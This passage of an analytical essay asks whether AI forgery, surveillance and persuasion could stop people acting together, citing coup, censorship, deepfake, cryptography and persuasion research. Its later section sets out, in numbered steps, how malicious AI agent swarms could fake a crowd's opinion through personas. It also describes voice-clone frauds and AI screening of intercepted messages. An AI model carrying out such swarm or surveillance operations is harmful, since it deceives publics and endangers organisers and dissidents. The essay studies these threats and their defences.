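Doubts also add up. Suppose that 90% of calls are genuine but there is only an 85% chance that enough others will turn up, and that joining a failed gathering also costs 40. Either doubt alone would leave joining worthwhile. Together they reduce the chance of success to 76.5%, and joining is worth −1.75. Ben can do the same calculation, and once Ana suspects that he has, her estimate of the chance that enough others will turn up starts to fall below 85%.

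All of this assumes people can't check whether a message is genuine. A signature they trust, or a visit from a friend, would immediately bring them back above 80%. The argument therefore depends on how well people can still check messages now that AI can forge voices and faces.

### When does a government fall?

Economists use a similar model for revolts. In the version in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), a government has a strength θ (theta), and it falls if the share of people who attack is at least θ. If θ is zero or less, it falls without any attack. If θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody attacks. In between, the outcome depends on how many people join. Those who attack gain *b* if the government falls and lose *k* if it survives, and those who stay at home get nothing.

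If everybody knew θ exactly, then in the middle range both a full revolt and no revolt would be equilibria, and the model couldn't say which to expect. A *global game* gets around this by giving each person a slightly different private estimate of θ. Everybody then attacks if their own estimate is below a certain cut-off. When the estimates are very precise, the government falls only if

θ ≤ b / (b + k)

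If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, as in the forged call, the right-hand side is 0.2. A government that half the population could overthrow is therefore safe, even though everyone would gain if they all attacked together.

This happens because people are unsure about one another. Someone whose estimate is at the cut-off can't tell whether most others' estimates are higher or lower, so to them every turnout from nobody to everybody is equally likely. A government that falls at a turnout of 20% then has an 80% chance of falling, which is just enough to justify the risk. The chance of bringing down a stronger government is too low. In this model people fail to act even though nobody has forged, blocked or overheard any messages, so trusted messages are not enough for cooperation.

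People may not behave quite as global games predict. Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given these games only limited support, and that models in which people reason just a few steps ahead often fit better.

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) adds a ruler who can use propaganda to look stronger than he is. If citizens receive a fixed number of signals and each becomes precise enough, the government becomes harder to overthrow. This is perhaps because people pay more attention to a precise source, so a ruler gains more by slanting it. The government becomes easier to overthrow if the number of signals grows instead and manipulating them all becomes harder as a result.

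Edmond's second result, that more signals help the citizens, doesn't hold if information control has strong economies of scale, meaning that slanting a thousand sources costs little more than slanting ten. Censors and propagandists have needed more staff to cover more sources, but cheap AI forgery could change that.

### Coups and radio stations

Coups are a good place to look for such effects because soldiers must choose a side quickly and may die if they choose wrongly. The political scientist Naunihal Singh spent hundreds of hours interviewing people from both sides of coups in Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983. The resulting book, *Seizing Power* (2014), studies seven attempts closely, as Good Authority reports, and also uses data on attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. During those years, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and half in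 Asia had at least one attempt.

Singh argues that most officers in a coup care less about which side wins than about being on the winning side and not having their soldiers killed for nothing. So they try to guess which side the other officers will join. Singh rejects two older views of how coups succeed, one treating a coup as an election that the more popular side wins and the other as a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* associates the battle view with the strategist Edward Luttwak, who stressed secrecy, speed and good intelligence.

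This would explain why plotters so often head for the radio station. They usually announce that they have already won, and spend little time arguing that they deserve to. Singh calls this "making a fact". An officer who doesn't believe the announcement may still go along with it, because other officers might believe it. Radio suits this because there are few stations, so each listener can assume that the others heard the same thing. Here a false message gets people to act together on the sender's side, instead of stopping them from acting together.

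In 1978 almost all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove the head of state, General Acheampong, but meeting without him would have aroused suspicion. Then he sent one of them a letter criticizing the command structure. The recipient used it as a pretext to call meetings, and the officers removed Acheampong without bloodshed. In 1981 Jerry Rawlings took power with fewer than a dozen armed men. The government had broadcast warnings about Rawlings and begged people not to cooperate with him, which made it look weak, and most soldiers stood aside. In Moscow in 1991, nearly all the top Soviet officials backed a coup, but they let Boris Yeltsin reach the parliament building and make speeches there. The plotters quarrelled and put off storming the building until their coup collapsed.

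These cases fit Singh's theory well, but others don't. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points out that the plotters in Turkey in 2016 seized the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and a newspaper, and still failed. Singh can answer that holding a station is not enough if the message is bad or the other side can still speak, as President Erdoğan did when he appeared on Turkish television by video call during the coup and asked people to go out into the streets. Rabinowitz's other example is harder to answer. In Ghana in 1967, plotters created plenty of confusion, but loyal mid-ranking officers simply arrested them.

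The statistics are weaker than the case studies. In a review also titled *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) notes that they rest on two correlations: coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them, and success tends to follow earlier success. Singh thinks a general who claims to have won is more believable than a sergeant who does. But a general also commands more troops, so the battle view would also predict that coups led by generals succeed more often.

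### Hidden opinions and deleted posts

Civilians also watch one another before they take sides. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls it *preference falsification* when people publicly support something they privately dislike because they fear how others will react. Kuran cites a 1970s study in which 18% of white Americans favoured racial segregation but 47% believed that most white Americans did. A policy can therefore survive for years after most people have turned against it. In Granovetter's terms, many people have thresholds low enough to join a movement, but nobody can see that. Once a few speak up, others follow, and opinion seems to change overnight. Macy and Evtushenko list Kuran's idea among the explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the fall of the Soviet Union surprised people.

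The weakness of this account is that nobody can measure the thresholds beforehand, so it can explain almost any sudden revolt or long silence after the event. The simple threshold model also leaves out people who take neither side, and it assumes everybody watches the whole crowd, when most people watch their friends and neighbours.

Censorship gives more direct evidence, at least of what rulers fear. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded Chinese social media posts before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly whether the posts were still online. In the first half of 2011, it covered 1,382 websites and 85 topics, from a popular video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. Including later rounds, the team collected and analysed more than 11 million posts.

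The censors deleted posts about events that might bring people together, such as protests, and during those events they removed posts supporting the government as well as posts attacking it. They deleted harsh criticism of the government or its leaders no more often than other posts. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that when the police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, both the number of posts about him and the share that censors removed rose sharply.

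That pattern makes sense if the censors wanted to keep people from finding out how many others were ready to act, but it is hard to explain if they mainly wanted people to think well of the government. They did it without forging anything, since deleting a post is enough to stop people from knowing that others have seen it.

The study is better evidence of what the government believed than of whether censorship worked. King and colleagues quote an estimate of 180,000 protests and other "mass incidents" in China in 2010, so people still gathered often despite the censorship. The censors may have kept local protests from joining up, but we can't learn that from deleted posts. The main data also come from before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, and censors may have become less tolerant of criticism since.

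### Do crowds matter?

If a few armed people decide who rules, it may not matter much whether millions of others can trust their messages. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups this way. In the model, a coup's chances depend on arms, command over troops and closeness to the ruler. Numbers have "zero marginal product", meaning that one more unarmed person adds nothing to those chances, so an unarmed crowd does not amount to even a weak coup.

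Capozza also has an explanation for why about half of all coups succeed, and why that share has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer. Plotters move as soon as the odds justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and reveals little about how strong governments are. This makes it hard to learn from coup statistics what makes a government fall, because plotters rarely attempt hopeless coups.

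At first sight, the data that Baker and colleagues use seem to point the other way. The data cover 839 country-years with a coup attempt between 1950 and 2021. Of the 82 cases with broad popular support, 71 (87%) succeeded. Of the 559 cases with an intermediate level of support, 55% succeeded. None of the 198 narrow conspiracies succeeded.

But these figures don't show that crowds bring governments down. People join coups that are already winning, which makes successful coups look popular. The zero is also doubtful, because plots that the police uncover before they begin are especially likely to be recorded as conspiracies. And since all these cases are coups, they leave open whether strikes and mass refusals to pay or obey depend on how many people take part.

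Capozza's model still treats coups as a coordination problem, but one for an elite. The officers must trust one another and have good reason to hide their plans from the ruler. Because the winners purge the losers, undecided officers have a reason to pick a side before they know who will win. If Capozza is right, premise 2 holds for a much smaller group than the public. Thirty officers who have served together for years know one another's voices and can meet in person, so they are harder to fool with a forged message than thirty thousand strangers. A society could lose most of its ability to organize from below and still have a working chain of command. Its commanders would still need soldiers to obey them, unless AI systems could do the soldiers' work.

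## Can people still know who is speaking and who is listening?

In the forged-call example, three convincing fakes for every ten genuine calls kept everybody at home because nobody could tell them apart. Whether AI could do this to a real group depends on how well people spot fakes and how else they can check a message.

### Telling a machine from a person

For text, the best-known evidence comes from a game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges messages with a human and a machine at the same time and has to pick the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 rounds of up to five minutes, with 284 participants. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. With minimal instructions, the figure was 36%. Most judges made small talk,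 but the few who said something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions identified the human most accurately.

How often people mistake a machine for a human depends heavily on the set-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook text from an older model, GPT-4o, for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. The same model was taken for the human 21% of the time in Jones and Bergen's game, where it had minimal instructions and competed with a real person. Developers have since released much stronger models, so Dennett's counterfeit people are probably harder to spot now. But the judges were talking to strangers, and the machine didn't have to imitate a particular person. A machine posing as Ana's steward would have to know what the steward said in the canteen last week.

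Cloned voices are a more direct threat to a strike call because they imitate a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 people's voices with a cheap commercial service, using two recordings of each speaker. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Listeners said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was a real voice and the other was its clone, but rarely when the clips were of two different people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was AI. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

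For video, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed about 118 students silent five-second clips of people speaking. The students spotted 52.6% of the fakes and recognized 76% of the real clips. *DF26* calls the first figure barely above chance, which is a little misleading. If the students had just been guessing, they would have called real clips fake about as often as they did the fakes, but they did so only 24% of the time. On average they were right about 64% of the time, the same as Barrington's listeners. Results varied widely between video generators, though. Students called only 25% of one generator's clips fake, almost the same rate as for real clips, so they could hardly tell its output from real footage.

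Software did no better at first. Shykula and colleagues tested nine automatic detectors trained on older face-swap videos. Given one fake and one real clip, the best detector would rate the fake as more suspicious about 70% of the time, and several were close to chance (50%). Retraining the best one on clips from a newer generator raised its score above 93% for three of the four commercial generators, but retraining it on clips from two other generators helped little or made it worse. So detectors can catch up, but their makers have to keep guessing which fakes will come next.

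These rates can be put into the forged-call example, where people join only if at least 80% of calls are genuine. Suppose that each call is a video, and that people judge it as well as the students did. They accept 76% of genuine calls and 47.4% of fakes. If *q* is the share of all calls that are genuine, the share of *accepted* calls that are genuine is

0.76q / (0.76q + 0.474(1 − q))

This reaches 80% when *q* is about 71%, so the police now need about four fakes for every ten genuine calls, up from two and a half. That is only a little protection, and it has a drawback, because about a quarter of the people who get a genuine call will take it for a fake. Ana has to allow for the fact that Ben might be one of them.

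The laboratory figures are only a rough guide to real life. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of phone scams, points out that most voice tests use short clips without context. Context can help a listener who knows the speaker well, but a good liar also supplies plausible context.

### Three impersonations

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call and saw the financial officer with several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. The criminals had faked a meeting, which is normally a good way to make sure that everyone has heard the same thing from the right person.

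Ferrari lost nothing in a similar attempt that July. A caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, wanted an executive's help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The third case comes closest to an attack on collective action. Barrington and colleagues recount that in January 2024, a call estimated to have reached tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the coming primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls, and a magician made the recording for $150. The calls displayed the phone number of a former state party chair, who soon heard about them from recipients. The state's attorney general issued a warning the day before the vote. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the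 phone company $1 million, though a jury later acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges. Nobody seems to have measured how many voters stayed home, but Biden won easily even though supporters had to write in his name.

In each case someone discovered the truth through a source the forger didn't control: head office, a shared memory, or a real person's phone. How much this helped depended on when they checked. Arup's employee checked after the money had gone, and a worker who learns on Tuesday that Monday's strike call was genuine has also found out too late to act on it that Monday.

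### Real messages that people take for fakes

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for what liars gain once people know that recordings can be faked. A politician who was recorded taking a bribe can claim that AI generated the recording.

The main experiments on whether politicians benefit from calling true stories fake are in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five survey experiments, they told more than 15,000 American adults about real political scandals. Some participants also read an invented reply in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. The false denial won the politician more support than apologizing or staying silent. It worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The researchers ran these experiments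 before convincing AI video was widely available, so people may be readier to doubt video now.

People seem to be growing more suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people judge whether clips were real or fake in an online game, and compared the results with those from the same game in 2021.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips that players called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
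| Real clips that players called real | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Müller and Choong's data suggest that people have become both more sceptical of recorded speech and worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The paper concludes that only the scepticism has grown. But if the players had only become more sceptical, they should have caught more of the fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. In 2021 they were 46 percentage points more likely to call a fake clip fake than to call a real one fake. By 2026 that gap was down to 35 points. The comparison is imperfect because the players were volunteers and the later game used different recordings.

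A smaller study shows more clearly how good fakes make listeners doubt real voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 listeners. One group heard them mixed with rather artificial AI voices and judged 81% of the human recordings to be human. The other group heard them mixed with voice clones and judged only 62% to be human, barely more than the 58% for the clones. Since the human recordings were the same, the drop must have come from the AI voices mixed in with them.

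Gabon had an early case of such doubt. President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months after a stroke when the government released a New Year video of him for 2019. He looked odd in it, and some opponents called it a deepfake, although nobody has shown that it was one. A week later, soldiers seized the state radio station and cited the speech as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Their coup failed within hours. Bongo's illness would have caused doubts anyway, so the deepfake theory may have added little. Still, the video was meant to prove that he was in charge, and it made part of his audience doubt that more.

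People trying to organize may be harmed more by doubts about real messages than by belief in fake ones. A forger has to imitate the right union steward at the right time, but an employer can spread doubt just by saying that the steward's video looks fake.

### What signatures and encryption do

Ben doesn't have to recognize the steward's voice if the steward signs the message digitally. The steward keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. A program combines the private key with the text to make a signature, and anybody can use the public key to check that the signature fits the text. If someone changes Monday to Tuesday, the check fails. A forger with a perfect clone of the steward's voice would still need the private key.

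Encryption hides a message's contents. Anyone can scramble a text with Ben's public key, but unscrambling it requires his private key, so a company that intercepts the text sees gibberish.

With these two tools, people can identify a message's sender, detect changes to it and keep opponents from reading it, even if the people are strangers and an opponent owns the network. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people, businesses and governments can deal with each other securely without "unconditional trust" in one another or in the infrastructure between them. Ana can't use either tool to find out whether the other workers have read the message or will walk out. A signature also proves only that somebody used the steward's key, which a thief might have.

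Both tools rely on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Nobody has proved that this has to be difficult. A large enough quantum computer could find the factors, though nobody has built one yet. The US standards agency NIST has already approved "post-quantum" methods that depend on other problems.

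### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

AI systems are now good enough at mathematics to look for shortcuts in these calculations. The shortcuts that the AI company Anthropic has published don't endanger anyone's messages yet. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which are the basis of several post-quantum methods. Goldwasser judged that threatening today's systems this way would take astronomical computing resources.

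Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a separate discovery in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and spies on foreign ones, had urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The companies said their findings were part of the reason. They also said that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

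They have also not said which standards are weak or how weak. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the US government hasn't either, and that dire rumours have spread in the absence of details. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main methods in use today. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him, along with British officials who confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

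The claim that there is "no immediate threat" is probably true, but it is little guide to the next few years. Both companies know more about the problem than anyone they are reassuring, and they are moving their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

People also disagree about whether the research should continue. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this work and then restrict it to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei writes that it's unclear whether all the companies complied, and the NSA has since pushed back on the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Goldwasser wants careful disclosure of dangerous findings but no slowdown in research, because nobody can assume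 that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is sound whoever makes it. It is weaker if a rival can steal a discovery instead of waiting to make its own, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work.

If the new methods hold and people adopt them in time, the damage to secure coordination should be small. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing is ideal because the world is choosing new methods anyway, and AI can help expose the bad ones before everybody depends on them.

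Green makes an exception in case AI solves all the hard problems, or we live in "Minicrypt", computer scientists' name for a hypothetical world where simple codes work but public-key encryption is impossible. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, had warned in September that public-key encryption rests on shaky assumptions that AI might overturn. Even in Minicrypt, people could still sign messages, and two people who had met to agree on a secret key could still write to each other privately. They would lose the ability to start a private conversation with someone they had never met, which matters much more for a national movement than for thirty officers.

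Changing methods late does more harm to secrecy than to signatures. Someone who learns to forge signatures in 2030 can't use them to disrupt a strike in 2026. But an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them in 2030, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting them for this purpose. A list of who agreed to join an illegal protest could still endanger the people on it then.

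### Who else is reading?

Opponents can often read messages without breaking any codes. Many messages aren't encrypted against the company that carries them, police can seize a phone, and any member of a group chat can pass everything on. In the past, the main limit on mass eavesdropping was labour. If a million people each send 50 messages a day and each message takes ten seconds to read, reading them all would take about 17,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A language model can do the first reading and pass only the suspicious messages to a person. It can also recognize a plan for a strike that doesn't use the word "strike", which a keyword search could miss.

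Some organizations already use AI this way. *MIT Technology Review* reported in December 2025 that Securus, which runs phone services for American prisons, had trained a model on years of inmates' calls and was piloting it on calls, texts and emails to look for planned crimes. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and its Israeli partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit used a system that scanned Palestinians' text messages in the West Bank and gave each a risk score based on suspicious words. Earlier that year they reported that the same unit was training a model like ChatGPT on intercepted conversations. Prisoners and people under military rule have little choice about which networks they use, so these cases don't show that a government could do the same to people with encrypted phones.

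Reading every message also produces many false alarms. If one message in 100,000 concerns a protest and the model wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about one flag in a thousand is correct. But a second, more careful model could reduce the false alarms, and a harsh government may not mind punishing the wrong people. In Granovetter's crowd, the government would only have to find the few people willing to go first.

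### Old forgeries and ordinary checks

People can defend against all this by meeting in person, agreeing on a codeword, or hanging up and calling back on a number they already have. Such checks can work even for large groups. If the steward spent two minutes on the phone with each of the 400 workers, the calls would take more than thirteen hours. But if the steward called 20 people and each of them called 19 others, everyone would hear from someone they know in under an hour and a half. However, a single informer could expose the chain.

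Forgery also hurt political movements long before AI could produce it. In 1970 and 1971 the FBI sent anonymous and forged letters to two leaders of the Black Panther Party, Huey Newton in California and Eldridge Cleaver in exile in Algeria, to turn them against each other. One letter to Cleaver was made to look as if it came from Newton's secretary. The two men broke publicly in early 1971 and the party split. They had real disagreements, so the letters may only have hastened the break. The campaign required agents who had studied the party's quarrels and could imitate how its members wrote. AI makes that skill easier to obtain, which matters more to a small employer or a local police force than to the FBI.

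Most people who clone voices today are after money, as the criminals in the Arup case were. A thief needs to fool only one person with access to an account, while someone who wants to stop a strike has to fool or unsettle hundreds of people who can talk to one another. Only a few employers, governments and political operators have a reason to try that. The many fraud cases show that the tools work on individuals, but they are weak evidence about whether the tools would work on groups.

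There seems to be no well-documented case of AI forgery stopping a large group from acting together. The New Hampshire calls were an attempt, but the candidate they were meant to hurt won. Successful attempts would be harder to notice, because there is little to investigate when a strike never happens. The FBI's letters came to light only after activists burgled one of its offices in 1971 and a Senate committee went through its files a few years later.

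## Can AI change what people believe enough to keep them from acting together?

Suppose the steward's call reaches all four hundred warehouse workers and nobody doubts it is genuine. An opponent can still try to change what the workers believe. A chatbot might convince Ana that the strike is a bad idea. It might instead fill the workers' online forum with invented colleagues who say they are going in on Monday, so that Ana still supports the strike but expects to stand outside alone. Or it might tell the day shift that the company is nearly bankrupt and the night shift that it has had a record year, so that the two shifts can't agree on what to ask for.

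Persuasion by itself doesn't weaken coordination. If AI persuaded all workers of the same thing, they could act together more easily, like the followers of Harari's AI-written cult. Persuasion can stop a particular strike by convincing workers not to want it, but weakened coordination means people can't act together even on what they want.

Faked opinion can keep people from acting together by making them think success is less likely. With the earlier payoffs, workers should join only if success is at least 80% likely, so an opponent can give them reason not to join by lowering their estimate from 85% to 79%. Splitting the workers has a similar effect if the two shifts stop believing each other. The argument therefore depends on faked opinion or a split public, but most of the research is about persuasion.

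### Persuading people one at a time

AI can now out-argue people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The shifts below are relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

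| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

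The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

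In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

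### Persuasion in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday life than these experiments, which paid people to sit through an argument. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

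Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. For a proposal to pay everybody $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted support by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

The tenfold gap seems to have several causes. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economics. Correcting for this doubles the effect to 0.068. The effect also seems to have faded with time. Among users who had given the chatbot a chance to mention basic income in the day before the final survey, the corrected effect was about 0.14, though these users were not a random group. The rest of the gap may come from the length of the argument, since the hidden remarks came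 to about 54 words per conversation and the open ones to 212.

A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but its users would probably notice. People rated even this restrained version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

AI persuades people well once it has their attention, but it rarely gets their attention for politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's election.

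An employer can get people's attention more easily than a campaign can. Many American firms have made workers attend meetings about why they shouldn't join a union, and a firm could instead make each worker spend 15 minutes with a chatbot. The effect wouldn't have to last, because a strike vote happens on a particular day. If 60% of the workers favoured a strike, a 21-point shift would leave 39% in favour. The shift would probably be smaller, since workers know more about their own pay than most Americans know about basic income, and they would know who had set up the chatbot.

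The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a rougher test of AI persuasion. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the ads came from groups linked to the Republican Party (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Republicans lost heavily, but that doesn't prove the ads failed, since the party might have done even worse without them. Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Ads also lack the back-and-forth that made AI so persuasive in the experiments.

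Still, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if laboratory results carried over to the world, somebody should have seen the effects by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that the results carry over. But Linch counts attempts to reshape common knowledge as persuasion, and the experiments didn't test that, because they asked people about their own views and not about what they thought everybody else believed.

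### Faking what other people think

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how AI could fake the opinions of a crowd. A *swarm*, in their definition, is a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. Put in order, the attack would run roughly like this:

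1. The agents map a social network to find out who follows whom and what each community believes.
2. Each agent takes on a persona with a face, a writing style and a history, and settles into a community, perhaps for a long time.
3. Personas in communities that have little to do with one another start to express the same view, each in its own words, and like posts that agree.
4. The agents try out many versions of the message and spread those that get the best response.
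5. Real members see the same opinion coming from people who seem unconnected, take it for the majority view, and start to repeat it.

Older bots were easier to catch because they posted the same text at the same time. They may also have achieved little. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the cost of human labour limited such operations and that AI removes much of this limit.

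Parts of the attack already exist. Fake videos circulated in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Russian network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that hardly anyone visits, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots before the midterms to inflate the view counts of fake clips, a crude way to fake popularity. Some of the clips showed film stars attacking Democrats. Schroeder and colleagues do not document a full swarm that has changed what a population believes about itself, and they describe their account of the harm to democracy as "conditional claims".

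Governments have faked crowds without AI. In 2017, King, Pan and Roberts estimated that people working for the Chinese government posted about 448 million social media comments a year while posing as ordinary citizens. The comments mostly praised the country and changed the subject rather than arguing, often when protest seemed likely. A swarm of AI agents could give a much smaller state, or a company, a similar ability.

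*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to measuring how AI participants affect a group's ability to agree. The experiment paired participants at random, some of them AI agents, for 40 rounds to describe the same abstract shape, then measured how similar the group's descriptions had become. With one agent in every eight participants, agreement was 8% stronger than in all-human groups. It was 23% weaker when agents made up a third of the group, and 14.5% weaker when they made up half. At three quarters, agreement was strong again, but the humans had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, listing triangles and squares instead of using phrases about things like a sitting rabbit.

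The agents in this experiment disrupted the group without trying to, because they started out more alike than the humans and changed less. The percentages are not reliable thresholds for real life, since describing a shape carries no stakes and a weaker AI model caused hardly any disruption.

Older research on conformity gives some reason to think that faked majorities can work, but that a single dissenter can weaken them. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had unanimously given the wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, but far less often if even one other person in the room gave the right answer. Ana may therefore need only one friend who says she is walking out. A swarm would also struggle in a warehouse, where workers would soon notice that nobody had met the new colleagues,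 but it has a better chance in a national movement, whose members mostly know one another online.

### Defending against swarms

Schroeder and colleagues aim to make swarms expensive to run, though they don't expect to stop every one. They want platforms to scan constantly for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, with public audits of the results. Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide suspicious posts, and researchers could test the detectors against simulated swarms. Accounts could carry cryptographic proof that a person is behind them without revealing who that person is. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies, would publish verified reports of attacks.

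Platforms have a reason to tolerate fake accounts, because these can inflate the audience figures that platforms earn money from. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that platforms publish audited figures for bot traffic and pay nothing for content that swarms have spread. They consider using clearly labelled AI agents to answer false stories, but call this perhaps the most dangerous of their measures, because a government could use the agents to suppress dissent.

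Most of these defences have weaknesses, as the paper acknowledges. Swarms can learn to look like real movements, and they can report their opponents as bots. Millions of people have no identity documents, and dissidents often need to stay anonymous. Detection could also do some of the damage it is meant to prevent. When a genuine strike call goes out, hundreds of accounts post the same thing within an hour, and a platform that suppressed sudden coordinated activity would suppress the call too.

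### Splitting a public

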